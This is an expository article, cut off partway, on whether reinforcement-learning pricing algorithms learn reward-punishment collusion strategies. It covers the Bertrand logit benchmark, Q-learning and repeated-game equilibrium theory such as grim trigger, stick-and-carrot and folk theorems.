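# Reward-punishment strategies in pricing games and whether reinforcement learning with large state spaces can produce them

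## The question, the pricing game and the learning algorithm

In economics, collusion is a way for competing firms to keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Firms that meet repeatedly in the same market can collude without a contract, and even without communicating, by using reward-punishment strategies. A firm using such a strategy keeps its price high as long as its rivals do, and answers a price cut with low prices that make the cut unprofitable. Each firm expects this response from its rivals, so it keeps its own price high.

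Interest in these strategies has grown because software now sets many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports an estimate that algorithms helped price roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon in 2015. Some pricing programs follow fixed rules that a person wrote. Others use reinforcement learning, which means they try out prices, record the profits and move towards the prices that have earned the most. In simulations, programs of this second kind have settled on prices well above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, and researchers disagree about why. The programs may have discovered a reward-punishment strategy, or they may simply have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

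### The pricing game and its benchmark prices

Much of the evidence comes from one small model market. It is a version of Bertrand competition, in which firms choose their prices at the same moment and customers then decide where to buy. Firms play this one-period game, the stage game, over and over. With two firms and a "logit" demand function it has become, according to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), the standard benchmark environment for research on algorithmic collusion. The usual parameters come from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Firm $i$ sells the quantity

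$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where $p_i$ is its price and $a_i$ the quality of its product. The number $a_0$ is the corresponding figure for the "outside good", which stands for buying from neither firm. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes. As $\mu$ approaches zero they become perfect substitutes, and the cheaper firm takes all the sales. At larger values a small price cut wins over some of the rival's customers but not all of them. With a cost of $c_i$ per unit, the firm's profit in one period is

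$$\pi_i=(p_i-c_i)\,q_i$$

In the standard version, both products cost 1 to make and have quality 2, with $a_0=0$ and $\mu=0.25$. For these values, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) gives a Nash price of 1.4729, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single period, and a monopoly price of 1.9250, which maximises the two firms' joint profit.

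At the Nash price, each firm sells to 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223 per period. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each sells to only 36 percent, since more people buy nothing, but earns 0.337, about 50 percent more. However, if its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm maximizes its profit for that period by charging about 1.66. Its own profit rises to 0.412 and the rival's falls to 0.201. The price cut is a mistake only if the firm loses enough profit in later periods to outweigh this gain, which depends on how harshly the rival responds and how much weight the firm gives to the future.

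Q-learning, the usual algorithm in this literature, can handle only a finite list of prices. Calvano and colleagues allow 15 equally spaced prices from about 1.43 to 1.97, and neither the Nash price nor the monopoly price falls exactly on that grid. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) gives the same firms 21 prices between 1.00 and 2.00, and on that grid the Nash price becomes 1.50 and the monopoly price 1.90. Small differences between the benchmarks in different papers are often due only to the choice of grid.

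To compare markets, researchers put outcomes on a scale that runs from 0 at the Nash outcome to 1 at full monopoly. Calvano and colleagues compute it on profits and call it the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm once learning has settled, and $N$ and $M$ mark the Nash and monopoly values. The same scale computed on prices is the collusion index:

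$$CI=\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}$$

The collusion index and the profit gain are not interchangeable. Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, so a price halfway between the benchmarks has a collusion index of 0.5 but a profit gain of about 0.71. The price grid is also coarse enough that the profit gain is already close to 0.12 if the two firms settle on the first available price above Nash, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

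### Q-learning and exploration

A Q-learning program starts out knowing nothing about demand or about its rival. It keeps a table with one row for each situation it can tell apart, called a state, and one column for each price. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates how much the firm will earn in total, with later profits discounted, if it charges price $a$ in state $s$ now and the best-looking price in every state after that. At the end of each period the program revises a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

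$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the new estimate of the entry's value, which is the profit $\pi_t$ just earned plus the value of the best price in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards that estimate. The discount factor $\delta$, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. Calvano and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.95 and analyse the case $\alpha=0.15$ most closely.

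Suppose, as an invented example, that the entry for undercutting is 6.75, roughly the value of earning the monopoly profit for ever. The firm undercuts, earns 0.412, and arrives in a state whose best entry is 6.00. The new evidence is 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.112, so the entry drops to 0.85 × 6.75 + 0.15 × 6.112, or about 6.65. Although the period's profit was unusually high, the entry drops because undercutting led to a less valuable state. The drop is small, which is why Q-learning needs to visit each entry many times.

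A program that always charged the best-looking price would never correct a bad first impression of the others. Q-learning therefore explores, which means that it sometimes tries prices that do not currently look best. In the setup of Calvano and colleagues the program picks a price at random with probability

$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$$

and otherwise takes the price with the highest entry. Exploration fades as $t$ grows. At $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, the value behind their most detailed results, the program explores in every period at the very start, in about two periods out of three after 100,000 periods, and in fewer than one in fifty after a million. Random choices alone bring it to each entry about 20 times on average. Depending on the amount of exploration, simulations took from about 400,000 periods to several million to settle. If each period were a day, the shorter figure would be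 more than a thousand years, though software can of course reprice much faster than that.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy under certain conditions when a single learner faces an environment whose rules stay fixed. The proof does not cover two learners in one market, because each faces a rival whose pricing rule keeps changing. No general theorem guarantees that their strategies will stop changing, or that each will end up with a best response, the strategy that earns the most against the other's strategy. Researchers have to run the programs and then check whether these outcomes occurred.

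### What the learner can condition on

The designer decides what goes into the state. Bichler and colleagues note that it could include past prices, the day of the week or anything else that might matter for profit. Punishment requires past prices, because a program can detect a rival's departure and respond to it only if the state contains some record of what the rival charged. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) gives this reason for including past prices.

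A complete record would grow without limit. Calvano and colleagues therefore keep only the prices that all firms charged in the last $k$ periods:

$$s_t=\{\mathbf p_{t-1},\dots,\mathbf p_{t-k}\}$$

With $n$ firms and $m$ possible prices, the state space, meaning the set of all states the program can distinguish, has the size

$$|S|=m^{nk}$$

With 15 prices, two firms and one period of memory, there are 15² = 225 states. Each state needs an entry for each of the 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. A second period of memory raises the count to 50,625 states and 759,375 entries. Bichler and colleagues doubt that Q-learning suits real pricing, because with larger tables it needs very long training and adapts slowly when the market changes.

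At the other extreme, $k=0$, there is a single state, so the table has one row of 15 entries. This stateless learner still estimates what each price earns, but its rule for choosing a price takes no past price as input.

### Two views of what collusion is

Economists call a price above the Nash price supracompetitive, whatever its cause, but they disagree about when to call it collusive. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, reserves the word for firms whose strategies "embody a reward–punishment scheme", so that a firm gains later from keeping to the high price and loses later from departing from it. In Harrington's simplest example, each firm charges the high price as long as every firm has always charged at least that much, and charges the competitive price forever once any firm has charged less. Harrington shows that high prices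 alone are not collusion with the hypothetical example of firms that lobby a government for a price floor above the competitive level. Customers pay more, but the firms are not using rewards and punishments to keep each other's prices high.

Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov write that "harm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices", and not from the pricing rules or learning algorithms behind them. Bichler and colleagues quote this passage and use "algorithmic collusion" in this broad sense, for persistent supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without anyone having designed them to.

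This objection seems right about harm, since a customer who pays 1.80 instead of 1.47 loses the same amount whatever the cause. But the cause still affects whether the price will last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop an algorithm that grossly failed to maximise profit, so high prices that result from error should not last long. Firms would have no such reason to switch if retaliation sustained the high prices. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because it assumes that a firm can tell when its software is earning less than it could. Harrington opens with a story in which two managers adopt learning programs they do not understand and keep them because profits rise. Such managers might also keep a program that falls well short of maximising profit.

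The cause of high prices also affects the remedy and what counts as proof of collusion. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, contends that mistaking high prices and apparent punishment for genuine collusion has already led to misguided policy advice. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach supracompetitive prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design. A high price is therefore not evidence that a threat of punishment sustains it.

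### Can punishment be ruled out?

In one sentence of their 2026 paper, Bichler and colleagues write that reward-punishment schemes, which reinforcement learning with large state spaces might produce, "can be ruled out in these environments", and they cite Lambin in support. It is not obvious which environments they mean. Just before, they mention Q-learning studies, including work in which the programs observe last period's prices, and an experiment with a bandit algorithm, which tracks what each price has earned and ignores the history of play. The claim differs greatly depending on which of these it covers.

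The claim is true by construction for learners without a state. Calvano and colleagues agree that with $k=0$ the programs "have no memory and thus cannot punish deviations". A stateless learner may lower its price some time after a rival does, because its profits have fallen and its estimates have shifted. But a drop in demand could have the same effect, and nothing in its pricing rule ties low prices to a rival's deviation. If such learners reach supracompetitive prices, something other than punishment is responsible. We cannot infer from this whether programs that observe past prices can punish deviations.

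Whether learners with a state learn reward-punishment strategies is a contested empirical question. A table with 225 rows, one per state, is large enough to hold such a strategy, such as charging the high price if both firms did so last period and the Nash price otherwise. Calvano and colleagues conclude that their programs learned to punish price cuts for a limited time. Lambin replies that a memoryless version of the same simulation also yields high prices, and that the apparent punishments are a by-product of two programs experimenting at once. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, keep the 225 states and reproduce the price war that follows a forced price cut, but find that it does not deter the most profitable price cut.

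Lambin's memoryless result supports this broader claim less strongly than it first appears to. It shows that high prices can arise without punishment, but programs with memory might still reach similar prices through a different mechanism. Finding out requires examining their pricing rules and calculating what a firm would earn by undercutting them, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do.

By most standards, 225 states is not a large state space, and we can infer little from a learner with one period of memory about how a program with a much longer record of prices would behave. A longer record would let the program distinguish more kinds of departure and fit its response to each. But in this two-firm market, each extra period of memory multiplies the number of states by 225, and Q-learning has to try prices in each state before its estimates there are meaningful.

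## What makes a punishment strategy an equilibrium

Whether a punishment deters undercutting comes down to one inequality. Suppose that two firms both charge the monopoly price and each earns $\pi^M$ per period. Let $\pi^D$ be the most that one of them can earn in a single period by cutting its price while the other does not. Write $V^+$ for the value, counted from the next period on, of everything the firm will earn if nobody cuts, and $V^-$ for the corresponding value after a cut. Keeping the high price is worth $\pi^M+\delta V^+$ and undercutting is worth $\pi^D+\delta V^-$, so undercutting does not pay if

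$$\pi^D-\pi^M\le\delta\,(V^+-V^-)$$

The left side of this incentive condition is the one-period gain from undercutting, and the right side is the discounted loss from the punishment.

In the standard market the gain is 0.412 − 0.3375, or about 0.075. Suppose the punishment is a single period at the Nash price, after which both firms return to the monopoly price. The firm then loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146 one period later, which is worth 0.109 today at a discount factor of 0.95. Even this short punishment outweighs the gain, so patient firms can easily meet the incentive condition. But the calculation assumes that the rival will punish.

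### Threats that a firm would carry out

A set of strategies, one for each firm, is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no firm can earn more by switching to another strategy while its rivals keep theirs. If the strategies deter all undercutting, the punishment never happens, so a firm can threaten something ruinous without losing any profit.

Suppose each firm in the standard market threatens to charge its unit cost of 1 forever after any price cut. A firm that undercut would then face a rival charging 1, and could earn at most 0.069 per period, by charging about 1.32. The threat deters undercutting at any discount factor above about 0.22, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But after a cut, neither firm would want to carry out the threat, because it would earn nothing by charging 1 and could earn 0.069 by charging 1.32 instead.

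Game theorists exclude such threats with a stricter definition. After any history of prices, the rest of the firms' interaction is itself a repeated game, called a subgame. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those reached only after a firm has deviated from the strategies. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be a best response when the time came.

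The simplest credible threat is the one in Harrington's example, a permanent return to the Nash price after any departure. This strategy, called grim trigger, comes from Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. During the punishment, each firm's price is its best response to the others' prices in every period, and nothing it does will change their later prices, so it has no reason to stop punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibrium, although the strategies are also subgame perfect.

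The one-shot deviation principle simplifies checking subgame perfection, because we don't need to check more complicated deviations separately, such as departing from the strategy every third period. When firms discount the future and profits are bounded, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, after every history, no firm can gain by departing from its strategy once and then following it again.

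To see why, suppose that no single departure from the strategy raises the firm's profit, and take a plan with a finite number of departures. The firm follows its strategy after the last one, so that one is a single departure and the firm can drop it without loss. The same reasoning applies to the last of the remaining departures, and so on until none are left, so the plan does not raise profit. A plan with endless departures cannot raise profit either, because profits in the distant future count for almost nothing. If such a plan were profitable, it would remain so if the firm returned to its strategy after some finite number of periods, which the finite case rules out.

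The principle suits strategies that depend on a limited number of states. For example, *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2014) describes equilibrium play by a rule with one "good" and one "bad" state, and verifies it by showing that no single departure is profitable in either state. For a pricing rule with 225 states and 15 prices, the check compares the prescribed price with the 14 others in every state, which takes 3,150 comparisons per firm.

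### A market with two prices

With only two prices, the whole calculation fits on a page. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, allow the firms in the standard market to charge either the monopoly price of 1.925 or the Nash price of 1.473. A firm's profit in one period is then:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges the high price | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
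| Firm charges the low price | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, but both earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one.

Grim trigger needs only one period of memory here. A firm charges the high price if both did so last period, and the low price otherwise. While both firms follow the rule, each earns 0.3375 in every period, which is worth $0.3375/(1-\delta)$. A firm that undercuts earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later period. Undercutting does not pay if

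$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta}\ge0.3679+\frac{0.2229\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta\ge\frac{0.3679-0.3375}{0.3679-0.2229}=\frac{0.0304}{0.1450}\approx0.21$$

In the remaining states, at least one firm charged the low price, so both firms now charge it and each earns 0.2229. A firm that raised its price alone would earn 0.1180, and its rival would still charge the low price afterwards, so the firm would not gain. Grim trigger is therefore subgame perfect at any discount factor from about 0.21 upwards. No other strategy can sustain high prices in every period at a lower discount factor, because a firm can always earn at least 0.2229 per period by charging the low price, and grim trigger already reduces a firm's profit to that level after it deviates.

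Under the win-stay-lose-shift rule, a firm keeps its last price if its rival charged the high price and changes it if its rival charged the low price. If both firms charged the high price, they do so again. If one undercut the other, both charge the low price in the next period, because the firm that undercut did well and keeps its price, while its rival did badly and changes its own. After a period in which both charged the low price, both return to the high price, so the punishment lasts exactly one period. The table lists a firm's profits starting from each state, first if it follows the rule and then if it deviates once.

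| Last period's prices | Rule | Profits if the firm obeys | Profits if it departs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | 0.3375, 0.3375, 0.3375, … | 0.3679, 0.2229, 0.3375, … |
| One high, one low | Low | 0.2229, 0.3375, 0.3375, … | 0.1180, 0.2229, 0.3375, … |
| Both low | High | 0.3375, 0.3375, 0.3375, … | 0.3679, 0.2229, 0.3375, … |

When last period's prices differed, obeying is better at any discount factor, because the firm earns more in each of the next two periods and the same thereafter. The other two rows give the same condition. From the third period on the profits are equal, so the comparison involves only the first two:

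$$0.3375+0.3375\,\delta\ge0.3679+0.2229\,\delta$$

$$\delta\ge\frac{0.3679-0.3375}{0.3375-0.2229}=\frac{0.0304}{0.1146}\approx0.27$$

Win-stay-lose-shift requires firms to be somewhat more patient than grim trigger does, because its punishment is shorter. At a discount factor of 0.95, a firm still does not gain by undercutting each time the high price returns, as the one-shot deviation principle implies. Its profit would alternate between 0.3679 and 0.2229, which is worth the same as a steady 0.297 per period, well below the 0.3375 it earns by keeping the high price.

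A strategy that lets cooperation recover is valuable if firms make mistakes. den Boer and colleagues observe that under grim trigger a single low price, perhaps the result of random exploration, sends both firms to the low price permanently. They suggest that if collusion implies that cooperation can recover, win-stay-lose-shift is the only candidate for it in this game. They also find that charging the low price in every state is an equilibrium at every discount factor. The theory therefore allows both collusion and low pricing, and it doesn't determine whether learning programs reach either of the collusive equilibria.

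### Choosing how far to undercut

The figure of 0.21 depends heavily on the restriction to two prices. A firm that wants to undercut must go all the way down to 1.473. It then sells to 78 percent of customers, but earns only 0.473 on each sale. If it can choose any price, it charges about 1.66 and sells to 62 percent of customers at a margin of 0.66. The gain from undercutting rises from 0.0304 to about 0.0745, while the profit during the punishment is still 0.2229. The threshold for grim trigger becomes

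$$\delta\ge\frac{0.412-0.3375}{0.412-0.2229}=\frac{0.0745}{0.1891}\approx0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues put the same threshold at about 0.4. If the punishment is only one period at the Nash price, the threshold is 0.0745/0.1146, or about 0.65, compared with 0.27 in the two-price game. A two-price market therefore makes high prices look easier to sustain than they are. All of these thresholds are far below the discount factor of 0.95 that simulations usually use.

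### Punishing harder than the Nash price

Firms can also punish by charging less than the Nash price for a while. This is hard to make credible, because a firm taking part could earn more in that period by charging a higher price.

Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, found a simple solution called stick and carrot. After a departure, all firms charge a very low price for one period, the stick, and then return to the collusive price, the carrot. If any firm doesn't charge the low price, all of them repeat the stick in the next period. Each firm accepts the loss because refusing would delay the return to high profits.

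Lambertini and Sasaki (1998), in *Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation*, write down the conditions for two firms that set prices. Let $\pi(p)$ be each firm's profit if both charge $p$, let $\pi^D(p)$ be the most a firm can earn in one period against a rival charging $p$, and let $p^S$ be the price used as the stick. A firm must prefer not to undercut the monopoly price $p^M$:

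$$\pi^D(p^M)-\pi(p^M)\le\delta\left[\pi(p^M)-\pi(p^S)\right]$$

It must also prefer not to shirk the punishment:

$$\pi^D(p^S)-\pi(p^S)\le\delta\left[\pi(p^M)-\pi(p^S)\right]$$

The right sides are equal because undercutting and shirking both replace a period at the monopoly price with a period at the stick price. Lowering the stick price makes undercutting less attractive but shirking more attractive. The strategy works at the lowest possible discount factor when both conditions hold with equality.

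In the standard market, this happens at a stick price of about 0.98, just below the unit cost of 1, so each firm loses about 0.01 during the punishment. A firm could gain about 0.0745 by charging a higher price in that period, the same as it could gain by undercutting the monopoly price. The threshold is 0.0745/(0.3375 + 0.01), or about 0.21, roughly half of what grim trigger requires. This is also slightly below the threshold for the threat to price at cost forever, and the punishment here, unlike that threat, is credible.

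What the stick adds depends on how much firms earn at the Nash price. With perfect substitutes and constant costs, Nash profits are zero, so grim trigger already takes away everything a firm could earn. In this case, Lambertini and Sasaki find a threshold of 1/2 for the stick-and-carrot strategy, the same as for grim trigger. With differentiated products, firms still profit at the Nash price, so a harsher punishment is possible unless the price grid rules it out. The lowest price that Calvano and colleagues' programs can choose is about 1.43, and each firm still earns about 0.20 per period when both charge it, so the programs can make a punishment much harsher only by making it longer.

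In passages from his 1986 article reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), Abreu saw the severity of credible punishments as the fundamental limit on collusion. The best stick-and-carrot punishment is the harshest of those that treat all firms alike. For some parameter values, it is also the harshest of all punishments. Otherwise, punishments that treat firms differently can be worse for the offender, but their structure is much more complicated.

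Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalised the idea. Each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the list of these is an optimal penal code. Suppose an intricate set of punishments sustains some sequence of prices as an equilibrium path. If each punishment is replaced by the worst equilibrium for the offender, the offender has even less reason to depart, and the new punishment is credible because it is itself an equilibrium. A strategy for two firms therefore needs only three paths: one for normal play, one for after firm 1 departs, and one for after firm 2 departs. The punishment need not depend on how the firm departed, and a firm that resists its own punishment faces it again from the start.

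Abreu's theorem implies that firms cannot sustain any more outcomes by responding differently to every possible history of prices. The state space therefore only has to record which path they are on and how far along it they are.

### The folk theorem

Folk theorems show that firms can sustain nearly any feasible and individually rational outcome if they are patient enough. A combination of profits is feasible if the players can generate it in the one-period game, possibly by averaging over several outcomes. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible to what they do. In the two-price game this payoff is 0.2229. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) notes that both properties are obviously necessary for an equilibrium and that, surprisingly, they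 are almost sufficient.

The proof is short if the strategy only has to be a Nash equilibrium. The players follow the desired path, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. If the players are patient enough, none of them deviates. However, the threat may not be credible, as in the example of pricing at cost.

Older proofs for players who do not discount future payoffs solved this by having players punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show why this can break down once players discount. If a punishment hurts the punisher more than the offender, the threat that makes the punisher carry it out has to be stronger than the original threat, and the next has to be stronger still. But making a punishment longer eventually adds almost nothing to its severity, because the extra periods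 are too far in the future.

Their own proof for two players avoids the escalation. After any departure, each player uses the action that holds the other to its minimax payoff, for a fixed number of periods $\nu$. Then they return to the original path. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. Set the minimax payoffs to zero, and let $v_i$ be player $i$'s average payoff on the desired path, $\bar v_i$ its highest payoff in any single period, and $g_i$ its payoff while both players punish. The average payoff from the start of a punishment is

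$$v_i^{**}=(1-\delta^\nu)\,g_i+\delta^\nu v_i$$

and the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

$$v_i>(1-\delta)\,\bar v_i+\delta v_i^{**}\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_i^{**}>0$$

The left inequality makes it unprofitable to depart from the desired path, and the right one makes it unprofitable to depart from the punishment. A player who departs during the punishment gets at most zero in that period, because the other player is holding it to its minimax payoff, and the punishment then restarts. Departing is therefore worth at most $\delta v_i^{**}$, which is less than the $v_i^{**}$ from complying. For a discount factor close enough to 1, some punishment length $\nu$ satisfies both conditions.

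With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minimax one another at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore use strategies in which the players who carried out a punishment earn slightly higher payoffs afterwards. These rewards are possible only if payoffs can vary independently across players. In their three-player example, everyone always gets the same payoff, so the punishers can't be rewarded separately and the theorem fails.

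The folk theorem shows that reward-punishment equilibria exist, but it does not predict which equilibrium players will reach. The monopoly price, the Nash price and most prices between them are all equilibrium outcomes for patient firms. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that any particular pair of programs has learned to punish. It also requires that there be no known final period. If everyone knows when a prisoner's dilemma will end, players defect in the last period because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small probability that a player is "crazy", meaning committed to punishing, can restore cooperation in a long but finite game.

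Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise a different objection. Even a subgame-perfect punishment may be implausible if it also hurts the punisher, because the players could agree to forget the departure that triggered it. They show that this possibility strictly limits cooperation in many games. The objection applies to managers who can talk to each other, but it seems weaker for two programs with fixed pricing rules and no means of communicating, since they cannot make such an agreement.

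### When firms cannot see what their rivals did

The strategies described so far require a firm to notice when a rival undercuts it. Calvano and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for many online marketplaces. They mention that sellers on Amazon can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. But in other markets firms grant secret discounts, and a rival sees only that its own sales have fallen.

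*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a closely related problem in which firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. Because the price also depends on random changes in demand that no firm observes directly, a low price could mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak. Green and Porter remark that a version in which firms watch their own market shares, which imperfectly reflect their rivals' prices, would be closer to the older idea of secret price cutting.

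The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they restrict their output. If it falls below, they produce the larger quantities of the one-period Nash equilibrium for $T-1$ periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime, and then restrict output again. Let $g(r)$ be a firm's expected profit in a normal period if it produces $r$, $F(r)$ the probability that the price then falls below the trigger, and $\pi^N$ its expected profit in a price war. The value of always producing $r$ in normal periods is

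$$V(r)=\frac{\pi^N}{1-\delta}+\frac{g(r)-\pi^N}{1-\delta+(\delta-\delta^T)F(r)}$$

The first term is what the firm would earn if the firms never colluded. The second is the extra profit from collusion, reduced by the risk of price wars. Producing more raises $g(r)$ but also $F(r)$, since extra output pushes the price down. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so no firm wants to exceed its share. The firms may have to accept less than the monopoly profit in normal periods to make price wars rarer or shorter.

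Price wars break out in this equilibrium although no firm ever cheats. Every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price, because it can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce. The firms punish anyway, because each would start to produce more if low prices had no consequences. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in a given week and a price war lasts ten weeks, which produces about one price war a year. They report that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

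A period of low prices is therefore compatible with successful collusion and does not show that any firm undercut the others. The model also suggests that a pricing program could punish its rivals without a direct record of their prices, as long as its state includes something those prices affect, such as its own past sales. Chance would then sometimes trigger punishments.

### How much memory a punishment needs

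One period of memory can be enough for a credible punishment, as in win-stay-lose-shift, provided that each firm remembers its own price as well as its rival's. If each firm instead copied only its rival's last price, a single undercut by firm A would lead the two firms to take turns charging the low price forever, because each would treat the other's punishment as a new offence. A firm that also remembers its own low price can tell that a punishment is under way and when to end it.

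With two prices and one period of memory, however, firms can punish for only one period or forever. After both charge the low price, the rule must prescribe either the high price, which ends the punishment, or the low price, which continues it indefinitely. A punishment of exactly two periods would be an equilibrium at discount factors of about 0.22 or higher, but firms with this memory cannot carry it out because they cannot tell its first period from its second.

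Having more prices to choose from removes this limitation. Suppose both firms respond to any departure by charging 1.43 in the next period, 1.47 in the period after that, and then the collusive price again. A firm that sees only last period's prices can now tell how far the punishment has progressed. If both firms charged 1.43, it is half over, and if both charged 1.47, it is finished. Any other combination except the collusive one starts the punishment from the beginning. At a discount factor of 0.95, this rule passes the one-shot test in every state of the standard market. With 15 prices, firms could use additional price steps to keep track of longer punishments or to return to the high price gradually.

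*Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) shows that the subgame-perfect folk theorem holds even when strategies depend only on the previous period, provided players have a rich enough set of actions and are sufficiently patient. For a fixed discount factor and more than two players, one period of memory can approximately support all equilibrium payoffs that are strictly enforceable, meaning roughly that departures from them cause a definite loss. For a fixed discount factor and two players, the result also requires a common punishment that works for both, and the paper gives examples of equilibrium payoffs that no strategy with one period of memory can achieve.

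A price grid is finite, so the assumption of a rich set of actions does not strictly apply to Q-learning. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) shows that with finite action sets, sufficiently patient players can still approximately sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax level with some finite length of memory, without communicating or sharing a random signal. The required memory may be longer than one period. Calvano and colleagues cite both papers to support their choice of a one-period memory, arguing that a large number of possible prices may substitute for a longer memory. This argument is sound for the existence of an equilibrium, as the example with 1.43 and 1.47 illustrates. It leaves open whether a program that starts with no knowledge of the game would find such a code by trial and error, since both firms have to attach the same meaning to the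 same prices.

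## How the state a learner sees could make punishment learnable

A firm that reasons about the game can predict how its rival would respond to a price cut, but a Q-learning program has to experience the response. It updates only the entry for the state it was in and the price it charged, so it learns about punishment by undercutting and then going through the price war. No punishment occurs in an equilibrium that deters all undercutting, but programs have to punish each other repeatedly to learn such an equilibrium. Exploration triggers this punishment by leading programs to undercut.

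The state matters to both firms. The punishing firm needs it to detect a price cut. The undercutting firm learns to value undercutting less than restraint only after it has earned lower profits in the states that follow a cut.

### Four periods of learning

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms each earn 6 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts earns 7 and its rival earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The learning rate is 0.5, much higher than usual, so that the entries change visibly. The state is last period's two prices. The rival already follows win-stay-lose-shift, so it charges the low price if those prices differed and the high price otherwise.

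The learner's relevant entries all start at 60, the value of earning 6 forever. Its other entries are 50 and are not used.

| Period | Last period's prices | Learner's price | Rival's price | Learner's profit | Change in the entry for that state and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both high | Low | High | 7 | 60 to 60.5 |
| 2 | Learner low, rival high | Low | Low | 1 | 60 to 57.5 |
| 3 | Both low | High | High | 6 | 60 to 60.2 |
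| 4 | Both high | Low | High | 7 | 60.5 to 59.6 |

In period 1 the learner undercuts as an experiment. The new evidence is 7 + 0.9 × 60 = 61, so undercutting now looks better than restraint, whose entry is still 60. The rival punishes in period 2, but the loss lowers only the entry for the state that follows an undercut. In period 4 the learner undercuts and earns 7 again. This time the next state is worth only 57.5, so the evidence is 7 + 0.9 × 57.5 = 58.75, and the entry for undercutting drops below 60. From then on, the learner keeps its price high unless it is exploring.

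A stateless learner can also find out that low prices are not worthwhile against a rival that punishes. If it went through the same four periods, its single entry for the low price would end at about 59.5, because that entry mixes the profits from undercutting with those from the price war. But a firm needs memory to punish, so two stateless learners never learn this from each other.

The example simplifies the problem by assuming a rival that already punishes. In a simulation, the rival starts out untrained too. If it keeps charging the high price after a cut, the learner earns 7 each time it undercuts, and the entry for undercutting keeps rising. Returning to the high price after a price war is profitable only if the other firm returns too. Each program therefore benefits from learning its part of the strategy only if the other has learned its part. A suitable state removes one obstacle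 to punishment, but we need to study the two learners together to find out what they learn.

### Following two learners with a differential equation

Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, does this mathematically for Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. Larger total output tends to lower the market price, so choosing a high quantity is like setting a low price. As in Green and Porter's model, chance also affects the market price, and no firm sees its rival's output. Both firms observe the same state, which their designers fixed in advance.

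The firms use actor-critic learning, which splits a program into two parts. The critic estimates the value of each action in each state, as a Q-table does. The actor is the current rule, which assigns a quantity $\rho(s)$ to each state $s$, and it moves a small step at a time towards the quantity that the critic rates highest:

$$\rho_{t+1}(s)=\rho_t(s)+\alpha_t\left[\arg\max_a Q_t(s,a)-\rho_t(s)+\xi_{t+1}\right]$$

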